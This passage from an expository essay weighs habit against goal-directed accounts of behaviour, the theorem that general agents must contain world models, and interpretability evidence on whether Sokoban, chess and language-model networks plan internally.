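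Wood answers that people who valued the stale popcorn should have said they liked it more. That doesn't fully address the point, because people can want something even if they dislike its taste. Wood also reports that when people watched music videos in a meeting room, even those with strong cinema habits ate less of the popcorn when it was stale. This fits a habit that needs the cinema as its cue, but it fits De Houwer's suggestion equally well, since people in a meeting room have no cinema experience to complete.

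A study with carrots and chocolate sweets is harder for De Houwer to explain. Experimenters trained hungry people to choose carrots whenever an abstract image appeared. Those with extensive training later kept choosing carrots more often when the image was on the screen than when it wasn't. The image seems unlikely to have made them want carrots more, though it might have reminded them that carrots used to be the right answer.

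Buabang, Koester and colleagues (2021) tested a similar possibility in *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips*. They propose that people who make slips are pursuing a goal with outdated information about what their actions will produce. In their experiment, participants learned which response to each of four cues led to which outcome, over one day or four. Two of the four relationships then reversed. People made more slips after longer training and under time pressure, as the habit theory predicts, but they also reported the old outcomes more often. The reports don't prove that the old expectations caused the slips, because a person who has just pressed the old key may infer from it what they must have expected. Defenders of the habit theory have also reanalysed the data and found cases where people gave the practised response correctly while reporting the wrong outcome.

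The two sides also disagreed about an experiment by De Houwer in which people earned points by responding to pictures of fruit. When he told them that different responses would now earn points, they switched, even after extensive practice. He took this as evidence that they had been working for points all along. Wood then analysed the response times and found that people were at first roughly 0.2 seconds slower on the items designed to encourage habits, though the gap closed over 36 trials. Wood concluded that they were holding back an old response.

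De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) called this analysis misleading and said a more detailed one supports a goal-directed explanation. Wood had already acknowledged a weakness in the data. Everyone had practised every item extensively, so the slower items might just have been harder. Luque's experiments avoid this problem by comparing different amounts of training.

Wood's most general objection is that nobody could ever refute the goal-directed view, because a critic can always think of another goal that an experiment hasn't ruled out. This is a fair warning, and Wood quotes De Houwer as admitting that a claim defended this way would be irrefutable. But in that passage, De Houwer argues that researchers should accept that the behaviour is habitual if further studies fail to support a proposed alternative goal. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues turn this into two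 requirements for a valid test. It must be sensitive enough to detect an effect of the outcome, and it must change an outcome that might be controlling the behaviour.

The popcorn study could meet the second requirement if someone measured how much each person cared about having popcorn with a film and checked whether this explained who ate the stale popcorn. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did something similar. They checked how well the devaluation had worked for each participant and found that apparent habits were more common among those for whom it had worked less well.

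Both positions can explain why a driver turns into a closed street. Wood holds that the street triggered the turn, while Moors and colleagues hold that the driver's goal didn't extend to individual turns. On either account, the driver set out because they wanted to be at work, and will turn back on seeing the barrier. Most people would not have made the trip on a holiday.

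## Must an agent that can pursue many goals have a world model?

A commuter who stays at home on a holiday adapts to a change of goal without retraining. Reactive rules can produce the same behaviour if whoever wrote them foresaw the holiday, and Brooks thought that agents could often do without a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this has a limit. If an agent does well enough at a sufficiently wide range of goals, someone who sees only its choices can work out what its actions are likely to do. The agent's policy therefore contains a world model, even if nobody built one into it.

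### The agent and its goals

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other.

The parcel errand doesn't meet this last condition, because none of the robot's four actions relocks the door or puts the key back. So suppose the robot can also undo everything it does, and that the lock is worn, so turning the key opens it with probability 0.7.

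The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal of *depth* n is a list of n such goals that the agent must achieve in order. The agent can also be given several sequential goals and need to achieve only one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault.

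The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible one:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n and doesn't choose its actions at random. The agent can remember everything that has happened so far, and it can have any internal design and training.

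### What a choice between two goals reveals

The robot could be offered two ways to succeed. It can beep and then open the lock on at most k of its next ten turns of the key, or it can flash a light and then open the lock on more than k of them. It locks the door again after each successful turn.

The robot's first action commits it to one option, because beeping rules out the second and flashing rules out the first. After that, it cannot affect the count, since each turn of the key opens the lock with probability 0.7. Its first action therefore shows which option it treats as more achievable.

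| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

The best possible agent switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7, so the estimate of P is 7/10 = 0.7. Someone who knew nothing about the lock could get this number from the robot's choices alone.

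A robot with δ = 0.2 can pick the less likely option only if that option's chance is at least 80% of the other's. The two chances aren't that close in any row, so this robot also has to switch at 7. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Repeating this for every combination of s, a and s′ produces a complete world model. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to find. With 25 attempts per goal, finding each switching point by repeatedly halving the range takes about five choices, so the whole model takes roughly 10,000. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at the goals these choices involve, which is less than the theorem assumes.

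### How accurate the model has to be

Each attempt adds two steps to a goal (turning the key in the locked door, then getting the specified result), and the first action adds one more. N attempts therefore need a depth of n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, this gives the following limits on the error.

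| Depth n | Attempts | Largest error if δ = 0.2 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.79 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.07 |

The bound is useless at depth 2, since guessing 0.5 also gives an error of at most 0.5. Surprisingly, the last column shows that an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still encode an accurate model if it keeps this up for very long sequences. The actual error can also be smaller than the bound. For ten turns of the worn key and δ = 0.2, the formula allows an error of 0.16, but the robot's choices gave exactly the right answer.

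Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the error at depth 51 with δ = 0.2 can be as large as 0.022, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent can manage with a model that covers only the more common transitions. Such a model may be inadequate when a rare event is dangerous, such as a fall down the stairs.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

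A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next state. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, no procedure can use its choices to narrow the possible values of P. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider a world in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

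Suppose the robot has two keys and gets one attempt at the lock. It should use the more reliable key whether the chances of opening the lock are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. It only needs to rank its actions, and a reactive rule can store the best one. The actual probabilities start to matter when the robot has to weigh several successes against several failures.

This distinction helps to explain what was wrong with an older and more famous result. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, such as a heating controller. Conant and Ashby measured its success by how low it kept the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome. Suppose a house reaches 20 degrees if the heating is high on a cold day or low on a mild one. A controller that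 sets the heating this way makes the temperature completely predictable.

They proved, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates it, that among the regulators with the least entropy, the simplest ones choose their response as a fixed function of the system's state. They called such a regulator a model of the system.

Richens and colleagues object that this function can be constant. If the house is so well insulated that low heating gives 20 degrees in any weather, the best controller always leaves the heating on low and doesn't need a thermometer. Calling it a model of the weather seems absurd, and nobody could use it to predict anything.

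*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) also points out that the original theorem's proof doesn't support the word "every", because it excludes regulators that are more complex than necessary. Its replacement theorem lets an observer attribute a model to any good regulator, but the model may be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the original premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects the difficulty to short horizons, because a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once an agent has to coordinate several steps.

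### Recovering a model from an agent that sometimes fails

Real agents are better at some goals than others. An agent might excel at most goals of a given depth but fail completely at a few, in which case δ = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested how much of a world model they could recover from such an agent.

The experiment used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. The agents trained on records of random behaviour lasting between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. Each agent then faced a simpler kind of choice, between a run of successes and a run of failures.

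With the worn lock, one such choice is between opening it three times in a row and failing once. The chance of three openings is 0.7³ = 0.34 and the chance of one failure is 0.3, so a good agent chooses the openings. If it needs four openings, their chance drops to 0.24 and it chooses the failure. These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later proved that choices between just two sequences are sufficient in general, and that the error then shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

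Every agent failed completely at some goals, no matter how long it was trained or what the depth was. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. This table shows their average error.

| Maximum depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least trained agents, because an agent's choices can't reveal more than it has learned. The best-trained agents had seen each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, so much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience.

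The recovery method therefore works well even when an agent fails at some goals. But the agents in this experiment had learned an explicit world model and used it to plan. Although the method used only their choices, it isn't surprising that those choices reflected a model. An agent trained without an explicit world model would have been a better test of the disputed claim.

Nayebi proves a version of the theorem that needs only a low *average* failure rate. Part of the error in his bound depends on that average and doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so longer sequences can't fully make up for uneven competence.

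Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that we shouldn't expect agents to be uniformly competent across goals. For an agent that uses websites, for instance, success may depend on a single step such as logging in. They prove that for any suboptimal policy that responds only to the current state and the goal, and any δ below 1, there is some goal at which the policy does worse than δ allows. This is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues than it seems, because their agents can remember the past. A policy without memory can't follow an instruction to turn the key on its first visit to the door and leave it alone on the second.

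The other half of their proposal seems more useful. They test an agent's competence at one transition at a time, and guarantee the accuracy of its model only for the transitions where it passes. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so testers can use it to check whether an agent understands a step they already understand, but not to explore an unknown world.

### What this means for reactive rules

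The argument doesn't apply to a set of rules for one fixed goal, because the rules never make a choice between goals that someone could observe. Such a set also holds little information. A list that gives one of four actions for each of the errand's eight states is one of 4⁸ = 65,536 possible lists, so it carries at most 16 bits. A world model must specify one of eight next states for each of 32 combinations of state and action, which can take up to 96 bits. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) derives a general figure for a policy that is optimal for a single reward, n log m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions.

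Rules that take the goal as an input may need to contain a world model, but a large number of goals isn't enough to require one. Nilsson's three rules for driving to a location work for thousands of locations, yet they contain almost no information about how likely the robot is to slip or stall, because those goals never require a choice that depends on such a probability. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

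Rules could also handle the choices about the worn lock. A programmer could store "flash" for every k up to 6 and "beep" from 7 onwards, and the robot would perform perfectly without predicting anything. But the programmer would have to know that the lock opens about 70% of the time, or find out by trial and error. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an agent should act by rules, but it gives reason to doubt that using rules means nobody has to learn how the world works.

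Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right if it means that a sufficiently general policy encodes a model, however the agent learned the policy. But an agent could still learn that policy through model-free training. Their argument implies only that learning the policy must be at least as hard as learning the model, because anyone who has the policy can compute the model from it.

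### Containing a model and using one

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version of the paper *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is more accurate than "need", which suggests that the agent consults the model when it acts. They state that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

Russell and Norvig's calculator shows the difference between containing information and using it. It looks up square roots in a table, which contains enough information to work out squares, since an entry of 3 for the root of 9 also shows that 3² = 9. But the calculator never uses the table this way. Similarly, the programmer's list for the worn lock contains 0.7 only in the sense that an outsider can derive it. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to examine its internal workings or change something and see how it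 adapts.

If someone oiled the lock and told the robot, a robot that plans could adjust at once, but one with only a list could not. Russell and Norvig's two taxis in the rain differ in the same way. The theorem doesn't distinguish these robots because it assumes that the probabilities never change. It therefore covers only the part of the test that changes goals, not the part that changes outcomes.

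*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt as showing that an agent that does well across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Handling interventions takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a green lamp comes on at the same moment as a lock opens. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lock switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the lock. It needs to know which causes the other only if someone might intervene, for example by removing the bulb or jamming the bolt.

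### When the agent can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, but a robot in an office sees only part of it. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about things it can't see.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that have limited information and may choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, so it would meet the condition at any δ of 0.5 or more, even though nothing could be learned from its choices.

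His extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so a blind robot that acts at random will eventually turn the key in the locked door ten times. Its only real decision is whether to beep or flash at the start. For that it has to know the odds, but not where it is, and it might achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and suggests that it might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

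The extension also depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, an optimal agent doesn't need to know any transition probabilities. So a capable agent in a partly hidden world doesn't necessarily contain a full model of it.

Nayebi reaches a weaker conclusion that seems more relevant to real agents. He agrees that an agent's success doesn't generally reveal the hidden probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. But the agent must keep track of whatever its tasks require it to predict. For example, a closed door may look the same to the robot whether it is locked or unlocked. Walking forward will fail if the robot has just locked the door and succeed if it has just unlocked it. A robot that reliably bets on the right result must be in a different internal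 state in each case. Its rule must therefore check something besides the camera image, and one stored bit is enough.

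## Do trained neural networks plan internally?

Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers inside a trained neural network, as a programmer does when giving a robot one bit to record whether it has just locked a door. Training adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs score well, and the result could be a large set of reactive rules, a planner or a mixture of the two. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't show which of these a network has learned.

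A network trained only to output good actions might still learn to plan, because planning can be the best way to find them. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible. There are too many levels to memorise, and a simple rule such as "push each box towards the nearest target" will fail on many of them. A network that works out where its pushes will lead should earn more reward, so training may favour planning.

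### Probes and interventions

As a network processes its input, it produces intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as which way a box will move later in the game. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score for each possible answer.

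A powerful probe might compute the answer itself from information about the present in the activations. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes of the same kind that are given only the network's input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also decodes all the steps of a plan at once, because a probe that predicts one action at a time could use its first guesses to construct the rest.

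Even if the network did compute the answer, it may not be planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. A network may also contain information about its future outputs that it never uses.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information that a probe decodes. Researchers change some activations while the network is running and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as it would if the agent were following a plan. For example, if a probe decodes a route through the left-hand corridor, changing the activations to represent the right-hand corridor should make the agent go right. Changing the activations that represent the *goal* would not by itself show planning, because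 it would also redirect an agent that follows goal-conditioned rules and never looks ahead.

### A Sokoban agent that benefits from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent by model-free reinforcement learning, with no world model or search procedure (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). Its network has a memory laid out as a grid, like the board, and updates this memory several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, the best version solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while an agent with an explicit world model solved 84% after the same amount of training.

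Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, and one of their tests was whether the agent did better with extra time. They made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agent gained only more computation. On harder levels, this raised its success rate by about 5%. A simpler network, whose memory was not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

Extra time to compute before acting should help a planner, but it might also help a network whose rules need several rounds of computation to settle on an answer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions, and that it probably helped by preventing short-sighted pushes that make a level impossible. However, the benefit was unrelated to how many states A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on the same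 level, so if the network was searching, it was searching differently from A*.

### Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal workings of an agent of this type. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

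The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". A probe takes as input only the 32 activations for that square in one layer of the network, so it has 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although sometimes one was missing.

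The arrows changed as the network computed. In some levels, they first marked a short route that was blocked, then a longer one. In others, the network switched which box would go to which target. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later behavior steadily better. This evidence that the network evaluates plans comes largely from selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that plans exist.

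To test whether the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the activations by similar amounts in random directions.

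| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random change | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for the random changes to the walking route had standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some of the changes must have worked quite often, but the gap is still large. The arrows also develop at about the same stage of training as the benefit from waiting. Versions of the agent saved during training gained more from extra time when their arrows were easier to read.

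### Searching from both ends

The Sokoban network seems to extend several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar network does this. Some of that network's weights encode how each action changes a position, which makes them part of a learned world model.

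Suppose five squares are in a row, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth. Pushing the box right would put it on the second square, so the network can extend the route from there by marking another push to the right. It can also work backward from the target, since a box arriving on the fifth square from the left must come from the fourth, and before that from the third. The two partial routes meet in the middle.

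The second half of this process resembles goal regression, because it replaces "box on the fifth square" with "box on the fourth square" before anything has moved. Strict regression would also add the condition that the agent can get behind the box, so the two may be alike only in that they search backward.

If a route runs into an obstacle, the network places negative values there. These spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

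Together, these studies provide strong evidence that the network plans in the ordinary sense, because it predicts where pushes will lead and uses those predictions to choose its moves. They provide much less evidence about networks in general, because the game suits this network's design unusually well. The network's memory has one location for each square, and the effect of a push depends only on nearby squares. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of another type and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

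### Look-ahead in chess networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues reported signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network, which plays strongly without explicit search. One of their methods was *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They gave the network a tactical puzzle, replaced the activations for one square of the board, and measured how much this reduced the probability it assigned to the correct first move. Replacing the activations for squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects.

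A square might matter for other reasons, such as being next to the king, so this result needs support from other tests. Jenner and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. They concluded that look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions. But they chose puzzles that are hard to solve without look-ahead. They also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

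*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addresses the second limitation. It presents evidence that the network considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead the network looks depends heavily on the position.

A wrong move doesn't show that such a network failed to look ahead, because its other tendencies can override the look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* investigated this by repeating Jenner's tests on puzzles where Leela seems to find the solution and then lose it.

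### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model asked for a rhyming couplet could improvise most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and then write a line that ends with it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, plans internally. They built an approximate copy of the network out of *features*, units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". They traced how these features influenced one another and checked the results by changing the original model's internal activity.

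Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", because a comparison is a natural way to introduce a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed as well.

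They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases, and usually wrote a sentence that suited it. In the carrot poem, similar changes at any token other than the line break had no effect.

This case is the closest in this section to reasoning backward from a goal. The model settles on the last word first and then selects earlier words that can lead to it, much as the robot works back from the parcel in room B to an unlocked door. The chain is short, though, and the model still writes the line from beginning to end. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present.

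### Do other language models do this?

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download, and their findings disagree. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning universal because they found it in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's activations for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at the end of the first line. The model then usually ended the second line with the new rhyme.

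Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why it matters where activations are changed. They used activation patching on first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", replacing activations with those from a version that ended in "fear". If the patch worked, the second line might end in "appear". They patched either the rhyme word or the line break after it. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

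| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the rhyme word works in all four models, but it changes the word that the second line has to rhyme with, which is like giving a goal-conditioned policy a different goal. Only Gemma-3-27B transfers the rhyme to the line break and uses it from there, mainly through five attention heads. The other models refer back to the rhyme word when they finish the second line.

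Probes could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but patching showed that these models make almost no use of it there. Ma and Rui conclude that a successful probe is not by itself evidence of planning. Their own test measured only how the line ended, so it doesn't show that the rhyme influenced the earlier words in the line, even in Gemma.

Maar and colleagues examined the words before the rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word, and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first one. The completions matched the original rhyme more often than chance in every model. This is better evidence of writing towards a rhyme than the change of rhyme alone. Shared subject matter could explain some of the matches, since a first line about the night may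 lead to a second line about the moon, which could easily end in "light".

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the preceding text to fit it. Steering Qwen-3 models towards new rhymes worked about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the lines written under steering led to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Near the end of a line, the models used the first line to determine the rhyme, which agrees with Ma and Rui's account.

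Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over shorter distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model they analysed this way, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening the equivalent features in models that had chosen wrongly made it more likely.

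Ordinary training may do little to encourage planning in language models. If a model wrongly predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still makes its next prediction from the text with "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may gain more from planning, as the Sokoban agent did.

### Networks that rely on heuristics

A network can also do well by using *heuristics*, rules of thumb that work in familiar cases without representing why they work. It can combine these with a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* describes a network trained on the board game Othello that represents the state of the board internally but still uses many brittle heuristics to make its predictions.

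Keyon Vafa and colleagues look for such heuristics by changing the task. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information about forces. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. A program that searched for a formula to fit the network's force predictions came up with a nonsensical law. The network had apparently learned regularities that were good enough for orbits but did not amount to Newtonian mechanics. (It chooses no actions, so this is evidence about world models rather than planning.)

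Transformers have been tested on navigation, which involves choosing actions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa's team trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. One model produced legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its outputs did not resemble Manhattan's. The models also became much less reliable when forced to take detours. Vafa's team concluded that the models had not learned a coherent map.

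In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the model with the 99% record and found a good map after all. When they inserted the activations for an intersection and then gave the model a turn, the model's representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of the streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%.

They traced the errors to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. On unusual journeys, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can dominate. The model may then make a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but is impossible where the taxi is. Training journeys began 9 moves from their destination, while half of those in the map test began at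 least 32 moves away. Removing the interfering activity cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

Failing a test therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a map, because it may have one and use it badly. But having a map doesn't make the model a planner. Beckmann and colleagues found that it chooses among legal turns using an internal representation of the destination's direction, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Removing this representation left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations. Knowing the direction isn't enough to plan a route, since a driver who always favours the legal turn that points towards the destination may end up at the river when the bridge is several streets behind. Like Russell and Norvig's driver who keeps track of unseen cars, the taxi model can represent a good deal about the world without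 working out where a series of turns would take it.
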